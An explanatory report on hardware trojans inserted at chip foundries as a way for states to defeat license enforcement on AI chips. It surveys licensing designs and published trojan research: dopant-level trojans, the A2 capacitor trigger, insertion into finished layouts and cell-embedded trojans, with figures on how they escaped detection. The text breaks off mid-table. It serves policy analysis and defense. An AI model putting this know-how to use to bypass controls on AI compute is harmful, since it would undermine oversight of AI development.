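# Hardware trojans inserted at chip fabrication as a way for states to defeat AI chip licensing

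## What is a chip license, and where could a factory interfere with it?

A chip license is a short, digitally signed message that an AI chip needs to keep working. AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Under a licensing scheme, each chip would carry license enforcement, meaning circuitry or firmware that lets it run only while it holds a valid license. When the license expires without a replacement, the chip stops or drops to a small fraction of its speed. The authorizer is the party whose signature makes a license valid, and could be the manufacturer, a national regulator or a group of governments under a treaty.

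Chip licensing grew out of a weakness in export controls, which bind the seller at the time of sale but do little to stop a smuggler from moving the chip afterwards. A chip whose license needs regular renewal is worth much less to a smuggler, because the authorizer can stop signing new licenses. An early full proposal was *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had genuine, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating license for that particular chip. CNAS wanted the module first for export enforcement and saw international agreements on large training runs as a later use.

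All of this assumes that the customer's chip contains the circuit its designers intended. Most companies that design AI chips have them made by a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry is often in another country, and a state with power over it might secretly have the chips altered so that the license check no longer works. Engineers call a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuitry a hardware trojan.

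*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why a government might prefer inserting a backdoor during production to attacking chips it has already bought. A state laboratory can open a finished chip and edit its wiring, but doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible even for a state. A backdoor inserted during design, fabrication or packaging reaches the entire production run.

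### One license cycle

The most detailed public design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, who would scatter thousands of security blocks across each chip. A security block is a small circuit that checks licenses and blocks part of the chip's work without one. Each block goes through the same cycle:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one use only. The chip's owner passes it on to the authorizer.
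2. The authorizer decides whether to approve. If it does, it signs a license for that nonce with its private key and sends the license back.
3. The block checks the signature against the authorizer's public key, which is part of the circuit.
4. If the signature is good, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Every authorized operation takes one unit off the allowance. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls until another license arrives.

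A valid license adds an amount L to the chip's allowance A, each operation subtracts 1, and the logic runs only while A is above zero. A starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that someone unplugs and carries off is locked when it restarts. Petrie chose this design, a deadman's switch that stops the chip if its allowance runs out before a new license arrives, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

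There is no settled unit for measuring a chip's use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists energy, memory traffic and arithmetic operations among the candidates, and reports Petrie's argument for clock cycles, which are easy to count and hard to falsify. For a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a one-day license would allow about 130 trillion cycles. Proposals also differ on what happens to an unlicensed chip. The blocks in Petrie's design stop the logic entirely, while a RAND Corporation scheme, as Ansari describes it, cuts the chip to 1 percent of its performance.

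The nonce prevents an owner from using one license twice, because each license is valid for only one random number and each request carries a new one. Petrie uses 128-bit nonces, so even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 36 × 10^12 / 2^128, or one in 10^25. O'Gara and colleagues describe another method. Each license carries a device number that ties it to a single chip, along with a serial number, and the chip rejects any license whose serial number is lower than the last one it accepted.

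The signature makes a license hard to forge. In public-key cryptography, the holder of a private key can produce signatures that anyone with the matching public key can check, but the public key doesn't help anyone produce them. The chip needs only the public key, so it stores no secret. An owner who takes the chip apart under a microscope can learn the public key but still can't write a license. Unless the cryptography itself is broken, an attacker has to obtain the private key or stop the chip from checking signatures correctly.

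### Who signs: m-of-n authorization

Whoever holds the private key can switch off other people's computers, and few governments would accept a rival in that position. Proposals for m-of-n authorization address this by making a license valid only if at least m of n named parties approve it. With five governments and m set at three, any three can license a chip, but a thief who steals two keys cannot.

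The choice of m also determines how many parties it takes to block a license. If n − m + 1 parties refuse, the rest cannot reach m. Blocking a license takes three refusals if three of five parties must approve, two if four of five must, and one if all must. A higher m protects better against wrongful approval but lets fewer holdouts shut down everyone's chips.

To enforce such a rule, the chip can store all n public keys and count the valid signatures on each license. Alternatively, the parties can hold shares of one private key and produce a joint signature, so the chip needs only one public key and a simpler circuit. Petrie recommends a quorum of this general kind as a defense against key theft. Ansari says nobody has built a prototype of multiparty control for AI chips and lists these open questions: how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not answer, who picks the signatories,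 and how much delay the approvals add.

An m-of-n rule protects the signing of licenses but not the circuit that checks them. A government that wants to run chips without its partners' consent would need to win over enough signers to reach m, or steal their keys. If it also hosts the factory, it could alter the chips instead, and raising m would not prevent that.

### Firmware or silicon

The license check can sit in firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts and that the manufacturer can update after sale. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) developed a firmware version because it could use security hardware that AI chips already have. Its weak point is that an owner might load altered firmware, or an old copy from before the restriction. Petrie therefore gives high importance to firmware verification and rollback protection.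 With firmware verification, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it, as secure boot does on a personal computer. With rollback protection, the chip rejects versions older than a stored number. Petrie also warns that owners could stockpile licenses and keep using them if the authorizer stopped issuing new ones.

A check in silicon is a circuit, such as a security block, that no update can remove or repair. It takes far longer to introduce because the designer has to build it into a new generation of chips and customers have to replace the old ones.

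A license check in firmware also depends on hardware, so a factory could still interfere with it. The firmware itself is relatively easy to inspect, because the designer can read it back from a finished product and compare it with the original. But the foundry that makes the rest of the chip also makes the circuit that verifies the firmware.

### From design to finished part

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, and several companies have a hand in making one.

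The design company controls the first stage. Its engineers write a description of the circuit's behavior in a specialized programming language, and they buy ready-made blocks from other firms for common jobs. Software, also from outside suppliers, translates the description into standard cells (small ready-made circuits such as logic gates), places the cells, and routes the wires between them. The result is the layout file, a geometric description of every layer of the chip, usually in GDSII format. The designer's direct control ends when it sends this file to the foundry.

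The foundry edits the layout file before making the chip. Features this small blur in printing, so the foundry uses software to distort the shapes in advance to compensate. It also adds filler shapes and test structures. The foundry or a specialist mask shop then makes the masks, the patterned plates used to print the chip's layers. An advanced chip needs several dozen. Because of these legitimate edits, the pattern on a mask never matches the designer's file shape for shape. The designer does not normally see the final version.

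Fabrication takes months. The foundry builds transistors and then many layers of metal wiring on round silicon wafers. Each wafer holds many copies of the chip, and each copy is called a die. Test equipment, usually operated by the foundry or a contractor, touches probes to each die and runs a program supplied by the designer, which is meant to detect manufacturing defects.

Working dies go to a packaging plant, which assembles them into usable parts. For an AI chip, the plant mounts the processor die beside stacks of fast memory from a third company, on a base with fine wiring. Either the foundry's owner or a separate firm runs the plant. TSMC packages many of the leading AI chips it makes at its own plants in Taiwan.

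The chip then goes through a final test, usually at the packaging plant or a test contractor, which also writes permanent data to the chip: serial numbers, settings and, on many chips, secret keys that go into one-time fuses. This step matters for licensing because a worker who writes the authorizer's public key into the chip could write a different key, by mistake or on purpose. Petrie lowers that risk by putting the public key into the circuit pattern itself, which means trusting the foundry instead of the people who load keys. After the final test, other contractors mount the chip on a circuit board, install firmware and build the servers.

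### Hardware trojans

Most hardware trojans have a trigger, which waits for a condition, and a payload, which then acts. A trigger might watch for a particular number in the data passing through the chip, count how often some rare event happens, or respond to temperature. A payload might flip a bit in a calculation, leak a secret through an unused connection, or shut part of the chip down. The trigger keeps the trojan hidden. If its condition is rare enough, the chip passes every ordinary test and behaves correctly for years, until someone who knows the condition supplies it. Some trojans have no trigger and are active from the start, so they have to escape notice in another way, for example by causing an effect that nobody thinks to measure.

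A trojan differs from a design bug because it is deliberate, and from tampering by the chip's owner because it is inserted before the chip is finished. Against licensing, the payload would be any change that makes the license check ineffective. A state could in principle also plant a trojan to disable a rival's licensed chips, since Petrie's list of attacks includes a backdoor that turns the security blocks against legitimate users.

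Where the change enters determines which records and parts would still look right afterwards.

| Where the change enters | What it alters | What still looks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Design, through an employee, a bought-in block or design software | The layout file and everything made from it | The chip matches the layout file exactly |
| Mask making | The pattern of one or more layers | The layout file |
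| Fabrication, in the processing of wafers | The physical properties of the silicon or wiring | The layout file and the masks |
| Packaging | Added or substituted parts, or the wiring between dies | The processor die |
| Final test and key loading | Stored keys and settings | All of the circuitry |

Comparing a finished chip with its layout file may reveal a change made at the foundry, but not a trojan that was already in the file. The design company can look for that kind of trojan by reviewing the design on its own premises. Foundry trojans are harder for the company to deal with because it never sees the masks.

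The stages also differ in how many chips an alteration affects. A change to a mask appears on every chip printed from that mask. This helps a state that wants a large stock of unlicensed computing power, but it also puts evidence of the change in every chip that the designer, the authorizer and foreign customers receive. A packaging plant can alter one customer's order and leave the rest alone, but it works with far coarser structures than the foundry does, and with a die whose internal wiring is already fixed.

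### What exists in 2026

No AI chip on the market is known to need a license from a government or group of governments to keep working, but several parts of such a system exist separately. Intel has sold licenses that unlock extra functions on its server processors. O'Gara and colleagues cite this system, Intel On Demand, as an example of licensing already in commercial use. Nvidia's H100 has secure boot, keys fused in at manufacture, and attestation, a signed report that lets a remote party confirm what firmware the chip is running. CNAS noted in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, but that commercial versions do not normally defend against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. These features usually protect a chip's user from outsiders, whereas under licensing the attacker may be the user or, in the case of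 a trojan, the manufacturer.

Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI by how close they are to use, as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Seven of the mechanisms monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Hardware off-switches like Petrie's are graded as requiring research and development because they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disablement gets the same grade, but Ansari rates it as politically speculative because importing countries would see it as a loss of sovereignty. Multiparty control falls in the speculative grade. Ansari based the grades on published literature, so they would not reflect unpublished work inside chip companies, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

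Chip licensing would take a long time to deploy by the standards of AI. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years, mostly to make the hardware resistant to tampering. Ansari, drawing on the same line of research, adds four years for the new chips to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years from a decision to broad coverage. CNAS suggested starting sooner with firmware licenses on chips exported to countries where diversion is likely, and accepting weaker security in the meantime.

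### Location checks and the bills in Congress

Lawmakers in Washington have concentrated on the more modest goal of finding out where chips are. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own private key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip must be within ct/2 of the server, where c is the speed of light. A delay of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server, and measurements from several servers narrow the area.

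A chip needs a valid license to run, whereas a location check only provides information and doesn't stop the chip from running. Each can be used alone, or designers could combine them by having an authorizer refuse to sign licenses for chips in the wrong country. O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner who can copy a chip's private key onto another device can have that device answer the location check from an approved address. This attack doesn't work on a license check that uses a public key, because the check doesn't rely on a secret stored in the chip.

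The term "chip license" can also cause confusion, because members of Congress nearly always use it to mean an export license. That is a government's permission to ship goods abroad, and the chip itself never reads it.

The main tracking bill is the Chip Security Act. The Senate version dates from May 8, 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and eight House members from both parties introduced the House version a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on March 26, 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to a press release from the bill's sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*).

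The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. Under the committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted." Rehman, a blogger without legal training, reads the text as offering about four options, any one of which would be enough. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), named on-site audits, company certifications and location pings, and let the Secretary of Commerce choose others. None of the named options disables a chip, and an exporter could comply through audits alone, with no new circuitry.

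Industry has disputed whether even chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that people at Nvidia had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm the account.

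As of December 5, 2026, the bill was close to passage but was not law. Its most likely route to passage is the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on the move to attach it and two other export-control measures to the defense bill. The House passed its own version of the defense bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and the two chambers then had to agree on a common text. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico.

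Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says Scott's approval was the last the package needed and expects the final text within days. But the head of an advocacy group quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at no more than 65 percent. The other two bills also leave license enforcement unchanged. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block certain export licenses, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

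According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on its own initiative at the end of November that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for audits by the US government. This tracking relies on software and contracts, so it adds no license circuit to the chip that a foundry could alter.

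## What have researchers shown that a foundry can hide in a chip?

Several research groups have put working hardware trojans into manufactured chips, and others have tested more kinds in simulation. Most of this work assumes that an honest design company sends a correct layout file to a foundry where at least one engineer is dishonest. That engineer cannot redesign the chip, and it must still do everything its designer expects.

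The engineer can add, substitute or remove components in the layout, as *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) explains. The hardest part of adding a trojan is finding empty space on the layer that holds the transistors, then running a wire from there to a signal that matters for the chip's security.

### Altering transistors without adding any

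In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed a trojan that needs no extra space or wiring. They doubted that a foundry could fit extra gates into a finished layout, and pointed out that anyone who photographed the chip's layers would see the added gates. Earlier dopant-level trojans had only made chips wear out sooner, at a time the attacker could not predict.

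Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly, so foundries implant traces of other elements, called dopants. Depending on the dopant, a region becomes n-type, where electrons carry the current, or p-type, where gaps left by missing electrons carry it. A transistor works because regions of opposite type lie side by side. Becker and colleagues swapped the dopant type in small parts of existing gates. Their simplest example is an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. After the swap, one of its two transistors permanently connects the output to the supply voltage and the other no longer connects it to ground, so the gate always outputs 1.

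The altered gate has the same outline and wires as the original. An inspector who strips a chip layer by layer and photographs it with an electron microscope can reliably find extra wires and transistors, but the photographs do not usually show which dopant is in the silicon. Some companies already used a similar technique to stop competitors from copying their circuits from photographs. Becker and colleagues took this as evidence that a foundry could make such a trojan and that inspectors would struggle to find it.

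Researchers tried a trojan on a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The design produces 128-bit numbers by encrypting one changing internal value with another, so an outsider has one chance in 2^128 of guessing a result. The trojan freezes one of these values and all but n bits of the other. Anyone who knows the frozen bits then has one chance in 2^n. If n is 32, an ordinary computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities.

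The weakened generator still passed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistical tests, because encryption turns even very similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. Intel's design also has a self-test, which feeds known data through the generator at every start and reduces the output to a 32-bit checksum. Wrong output has one chance in 2^32 of producing the right checksum. Becker and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need about two billion simulated tries to find frozen values that pass.

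They also targeted part of the AES cipher, in a version designed to resist attackers who try to work out the key from the chip's power use. They altered two gates so that one combination of inputs drew extra power. The logic stayed correct, so no test of it could find the trojan. In simulation, someone who knew about the change could easily pick out the correct key, while the standard power attacks that the team tried worked no better than before.

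Becker and colleagues simulated both trojans but did not have either manufactured. The simulations used a public library of standard cells for a 45-nanometer process (the number names a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer). The researchers also knew more than a foundry would, because they had built both targets themselves and Intel had published how its generator works and tests itself. For the cipher, they found a suitable gate by simulating the circuit and trying candidates, which a foundry could also do once it had worked out the circuit from the layout.

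Dopant-level trojans cannot have an elaborate trigger, because a trigger that counts events or recognizes a sequence needs its own circuitry and this method adds none. The fault is therefore always active and has to be one that nobody will notice, such as random numbers that are less random than they look. Yang, Hicks and colleagues argue in *A2* (2016) that being always active makes these trojans easier to catch in ordinary testing. They describe a later variant that acts only when the supply voltage dips, but an attacker needs access to the chip's power supply to use it.

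Yang and colleagues also cite a 2014 study that weakened the claim of invisibility. It found that imaging a chip down to the contacts, where the wiring meets the transistors, reveals the altered connections. Imaging to that depth costs an estimated 16 times as much as stopping at the metal layers.

### A2, a trigger made from a capacitor

Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan wanted to build a trojan that takes up almost no space and has a very selective trigger. They assume the attacker works at the foundry, has only the layout file, and cannot enlarge the chip or move anything already on it. A trusted party then tests the finished chips with tests the attacker has never seen, so the trigger has to be very unlikely to occur during testing.

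A common trigger is a digital counter that activates the payload after a rare event has happened many times, but counters take up a lot of space. The A2 trojan instead uses a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, connected to a wire that seldom changes value in normal use. Each time the wire switches from 0 to 1 and back, a little charge flows into the capacitor. Charge also leaks out constantly, so occasional switching leaves the capacitor nearly empty. If the wire switches rapidly, charge arrives faster than it leaks away, and the payload activates when the voltage passes a threshold.

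Each switch raises the capacitor's voltage V by

ΔV = k(V_DD − V),

where V_DD is the chip's supply voltage and k is a fixed fraction. The steps get smaller as the capacitor fills, and the voltage stops rising once each step only replaces what has leaked since the last one. If that happens below the threshold, the trojan stays inactive however long the switching goes on. A digital counter without a reset would eventually reach its target after years of occasional events, whereas the capacitor needs a burst. It also empties by itself afterwards, which returns the trojan to its inactive state.

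The team put the trojan into the OR1200, a processor whose design is public. The payload changed a single stored bit that records whether the current program has full control of the machine. The trigger was a wire that switches when a program divides by zero. Ordinary software hardly ever does this repeatedly, but an attacker can write a program that does it over and over. The team had many other wires to choose from, since about 3 percent of the processor's wires were almost inactive in one benchmark program. A second version monitored two wires and acted only if both capacitors filled, which made accidental activation even less likely.

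Yang and colleagues had the processor manufactured in a 65-nanometer process. The chip measured 2.1 square millimeters, and the trojan took up less than 0.08 percent of that area. The capacitor trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometers, about the size of one or two ordinary cells. The team also designed a digital trojan to do the same job, which needed 91 cells and 382 square micrometers, about 30 times the area of the capacitor trigger. An earlier digital design needed only 25 gates, but two rare events would set it off, compared with dozens for A2.

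Both versions worked on all 10 chips the team tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. The team also measured copies of the trigger outside the processor, where it could control the switching directly. These took an average of 7 to 14 switches to activate, depending on the version and the switching rate, and simulation had predicted each average to within two switches. That accuracy is useful to an attacker who cannot afford to make trial chips. The weakest results came at slow switching rates. One version failed to activate on two of the 10 chips at the lowest rate in its test series, about 11 million switches a second. Heat also made activation harder because the charge leaked away faster.

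The team ran five ordinary programs from different categories of a standard benchmark collection, and none triggered the trojan at any of the six temperatures. This is good evidence that the trojan stays inactive in routine use, but a commercial processor runs far more than five programs over its life. An accidental activation might also go unnoticed. Yang and colleagues point out that most harmless software behaves the same with or without full control of the machine, so a tester would have to be checking the bit that grants that control.

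The trojan's effect on power and speed was too small to stand out:

| | Effect of the trojan | Normal level or variation |
|---|---|---|
| Power | At most 0.5 microwatts (simulated) | 16,600 to 23,700 microwatts, depending on the program |
| Delay on the tapped wire | About 1.2 picoseconds (simulated) | A clock period of 4,000 picoseconds |

Yang and colleagues had to simulate the trigger's power draw because their equipment could not measure anything so small. Even when the processor ran a single program, its measured power varied by up to 3 microwatts in either direction, six times the maximum the trigger would draw. The delay the trigger adds is 0.03 percent of the clock period (the paper's figure of 0.33 percent is an arithmetic error). They consider a delay this short nearly impossible to measure without a special high-resolution timer on the chip.

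The main reservation about A2 is that the team chose its targets already knowing what each wire did, because they had turned the OR1200's public source code into a layout themselves. A foundry receives only unnamed shapes, so it would first have to recover the netlist, the list of a chip's gates and the connections between them. It could do this with the software that design companies already use to check their own layouts, then simulate the netlist to find wires that rarely switch.

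Finding the right bit to change is harder. Yang and colleagues tested this step on a netlist without meaningful names. They wrote programs that made the privilege bit change at particular moments, then looked for the element that changed at exactly those moments. The method worked, but they knew the OR1200 well and had its full public specification. They also mention that an accomplice at the design company could provide a shortcut, which would suit an intelligence service.

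### Adding a circuit to a finished layout

A2 is so small that its makers could place and wire it by hand. Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, tested whether a foundry employee could add a much larger trojan, and how long it would take. The time matters because a lone employee may have only the short period when the foundry prepares a customer's file for production. Other groups had already made chips containing trojans, but had not explained how they added the extra circuits to the layout.

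Perez and Pagliarini used the engineering change order, a standard feature of commercial design software. Designers use it to correct small mistakes late in a project without redoing the layout. The software fits new cells into gaps and connects them without moving the existing cells. Almost every digital layout has these gaps because the wires need room, and designers fill them with cells that have no logical function.

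One research team designed a chip with four encryption circuits, two for AES and two for Present, a cipher meant for small devices. Acting as the attacker, they then added a trojan to each circuit. When an encryption finishes, the trojan reads the secret key two bits at a time and draws one of four levels of current, depending on the two bits. The chip still encrypts correctly, but someone who measures its power use can read off the key.

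A foundry made the chip in a 65-nanometer process, and the trojans worked on all 25 samples. The team had chosen crowded layouts, with cells already covering 69 to 75 percent of the area. The trojans raised this to 73 to 82 percent, and the circuits still ran at their intended speed. The fastest AES circuit gave the weakest signal, at about a quarter of the planned strength, because the software had scattered the trojan's cells among distant gaps. The team could still tell the four levels apart on any single chip.

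The whole attack took 1 hour and 11 minutes of computer time. Most of this went into recovering the netlist and estimating the chip's speed and power. Adding all four trojans took 6 minutes. Rebuilding the layout with the trojans included would have taken more than 6 hours.

Those 71 minutes do not include the time needed to find the wires that carry the key. Perez and Pagliarini give no estimate for this because they say it depends too much on the attacker's skill. They assume that an attacker can recognize an AES circuit by its regular structure, but they had designed the chip and already knew where everything was. The bench test was convenient in other ways. The team could switch on one encryption circuit at a time, which removed most of the background noise, and they chose the key themselves, arranging its first eight bits to show all four current levels.

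These trojans are also easier to find than A2. Perez and Pagliarini expect that anyone who took the chip apart and imaged it would probably notice them because of their size and the number of wires they connect to. Because the trojans act after every encryption, they change the chip's power use in a regular pattern that specialized tests could detect. A trigger that fired less often would remove the pattern but add cells.

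### Finding the target from the layout alone

The largest gap in this work was the search for the right wires, which the same group then tried to automate. Hepp, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *A Pragmatic Methodology for Blind Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, assume an attacker who has only the layout and cannot find the important signals by eye. Their software recovers the netlist and then estimates what each signal does by looking at, for example, how often it changes and whether it helps control the circuit or carries data. The software uses these estimates to choose where to connect the trojan.

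*Security-Aware Physical Synthesis of Integrated Circuits*, a doctoral thesis (Perez, 2023), summarizes tests of 96 combinations of trigger, payload and target. The targets were three encryption-related circuits and PULPino, a small general-purpose microcontroller. The software found suitable signals automatically and added trojans of up to hundreds of cells in the crowded layouts.

Insertion partly failed in two of the four designs, the microcontroller and a circuit for the SHA-256 hash function. Those layouts had the most empty space, so free space was a poor guide to how easily an attacker could alter a chip.

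The 96 trials were on layouts, and the group did not report manufacturing chips from them. The trials do show that a foundry can make some progress toward inserting a trojan without the designer's names for the parts of the circuit. But the software could use any signal that suited some attack, which is easier than finding one particular signal. An attacker who needs to change a specific function of the chip has far fewer places to connect a trojan.

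### Trojans inside standard cells

In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (July 2026), Saravanan, Paria and colleagues moved the trojan into the standard cells. Designers take these cells from a library instead of drawing them, and the library usually comes from the foundry or a company it has licensed. If the supplier has hidden a trojan in a cell, the design company unknowingly builds it into its own chip.

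The altered cell behaves normally until its inputs go through a particular rare sequence, and then gives a wrong output. The netlist records only which cells the chip uses and how they connect, so the trojan doesn't change it. Saravanan and colleagues simulated the attack with a 45-nanometer cell library on four public designs. The table gives the extra area and power from altering 20 cells in each design.

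| Design | Gates | Extra area | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UART (a serial port) | 1,990 | 3.63% | 2.97% |
| SHA (a hash function) | 7,309 | 2.31% | 1.81% |
| S38584 (a standard test circuit) | 9,785 | 1.51% | 0.94% |
| AES (a cipher) | 160,756 | 0.05% | 0.04% |

The trojans add a roughly fixed amount of circuitry, so they take up a smaller share of a larger chip. The overhead rises in proportion to the number of cells altered. With 100 altered cells, the SHA design grew by about 11.5 percent and used about 9 percent more power.

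None of the detection methods the team tried found a trojan. They ran up to 100,000 random test inputs, used two programs that deliberately create rare conditions, applied machine-learning detectors, and checked whether the netlists of the altered and original designs were logically equivalent. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the machine-learning detectors and the equivalence check examine the netlist, which the attack leaves unchanged. The team also did not try imaging or power measurements, which examine the physical chip.

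The attack also requires knowledge that a foundry may not have in time. Saravanan and colleagues assume that the supplier alters the library before the design company uses it, but their software chooses which cells to alter by analyzing the finished netlist, which does not exist until the company has used the library. A foundry could get around this if it knew an earlier version of the chip well or had a source inside the design company. It might also alter the cells after the layout arrives, but the study did not test this.

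### From small test chips to large processors

Every target in these studies is far smaller than an AI chip. The A2 processor had about 100,000 gates and the largest design in the 2026 study had about 160,000, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. Perez calls the chip with four encryption circuits tiny by the standards of typical commercial products. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) likewise complain that the public examples researchers use to test detection methods are too small. Industrial chips can have millions of wires and tens of millions of connections between components.

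A trojan's area and power are harder to notice on a larger chip, as the 2026 figures show. Popryho and colleagues found that size and realism also matter for software that looks for trojans in netlists. They generated trojan-like patterns in industrial-scale designs, and leading machine-learning detectors missed them. The patterns leave the chip's function unchanged and exist only in netlists, so the result doesn't show that a foundry could build such trojans.

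A larger chip is harder for the attacker to understand. Recovering its netlist and analyzing its timing and power take longer, according to Perez and Pagliarini, but adding the trojan's cells does not, because the software changes only a small area. They suggest that an attacker could save time by using cruder estimates, though the trojan would then be easier to detect or less likely to work. Cutting out one part of the layout and analyzing it separately would also be faster, but they did not attempt this and warn that putting the part back could damage the design.

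These limits would be looser for a state than for the lone employee Perez and Pagliarini consider. If the foundry's managers cooperate, a team can study the layout, and the work doesn't have to fit into one person's shift. They could also study the previous generation of the chip beforehand. The team's time would still be limited, because the customer expects delivery on schedule.

Yang and colleagues expected A2 to work on far more complex processors, such as Intel's and AMD's, because these have more wires that rarely switch and the trojan still needs to change only one bit. But they foresaw a problem with large processors, which have several copies of the same unit. An attacker's program cannot be sure which copy it will use, so the trojan would have to monitor the same wire in every copy or work only some of the time.

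A2's trigger depends on charge leaking slowly, which made the 65-nanometer process an awkward choice because charge escapes through its transistors' very thin insulation. Yang and colleagues used that process because it was cheap, and noted that newer processes use different insulating materials that leak less. This suggests that the trigger should be easier to build on a modern chip, but they did not test this.

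## Could a hidden circuit disable license enforcement on an AI chip?

Nobody has published an attempt to defeat a license check by altering a chip at the foundry, and there is no licensed AI chip to try it on. Published trojans have targeted small processors and encryption circuits. Any answer for an AI chip must be inferred from those results and from published designs for license enforcement, whose designers have also described the attacks they expect.

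A license check has a yes-or-no result, like the privilege bit that the A2 trojan changed, so in principle a very small alteration could defeat it. O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing mechanism into the license, a meter that counts the chip's use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip. Signatures protect only the license, so the chip can keep running without a genuine one if someone bypasses the throttle or makes the meter miscount.

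### Why more signers do not help

Under m-of-n authorization, an unaltered chip counts the valid signatures on a license, s, and runs if s ≥ m. Now suppose the foundry has added a trojan to the check. Let t be 0 while the trojan is dormant and 1 once someone has supplied its trigger. The altered chip runs if

s ≥ m or t = 1.

The second condition does not depend on m or n, so a government that knows the trigger needs no keys, whether the chip counts separate signatures or checks one joint signature.

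*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper about sharing control over AI agents among the people they affect, splits licensing into two parts. People make the slow decision to issue a license, which happens outside the chip, and a fast circuit on the chip counts use and enforces a limit. The paper treats custody of the signing key as a basic trust assumption and suggests splitting the key among representatives. Separately, the circuit can be trusted only if the factory built it as designed.

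Losing license enforcement would matter most if states used licenses as a mutual veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses giving each bloc of states the power to disable much of the others' AI computing. States would rarely use the veto, but those that had fallen behind could threaten to use it in negotiations. A trojan would make the veto one-sided, because the state that knew the trigger could keep its own chips running after the others refused to sign licenses for them, and could still stop the others' chips by refusing to sign. The others might not find out until they tried to use the veto.

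Attestation, a chip's signed report on what firmware it is running, would not expose the trojan either. An altered chip could run exactly the approved firmware, and its report would then be accurate without revealing the change to the hardware. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists as a weakness of today's secure processors that their attestation depends on trusting the chip manufacturer.

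### Petrie's thousands of security blocks

Petrie's embedded off-switch is the most developed attempt to make a license check hard to remove. Each of its security blocks does a small job the chip needs, such as part of an addition or the routing of data, and stops when its usage allowance runs out. The blocks work independently, so bypassing one leaves the others in force. Petrie aims to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once.

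Ten thousand blocks would contain about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures. A compact published design for that circuit needs about 9,000 gates, which at four transistors per gate gives Petrie's figure of under 40,000 transistors per block. The larger drawbacks are in engineering, since the blocks would complicate the chip's layout and a flaw in them could lock out legitimate users.

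Petrie writes in the introduction that an attacker would have to defeat all of the blocks, but in the description of the design that a majority would be enough. The actual number depends on how much of a chip can fail before its results become useless, and nobody has built a chip with this design to find out.

Petrie wants to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and considers two kinds of attacker. The main one is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion and expert staff. The more ambitious threat model covers a state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds and may have helped design or manufacture them. A foundry trojan fits only the second model, and imperfectly, because the state would have to insert it secretly, perhaps years before openly trying to unlock the chips.

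| Attack | Petrie's main defenses |
|---|---|
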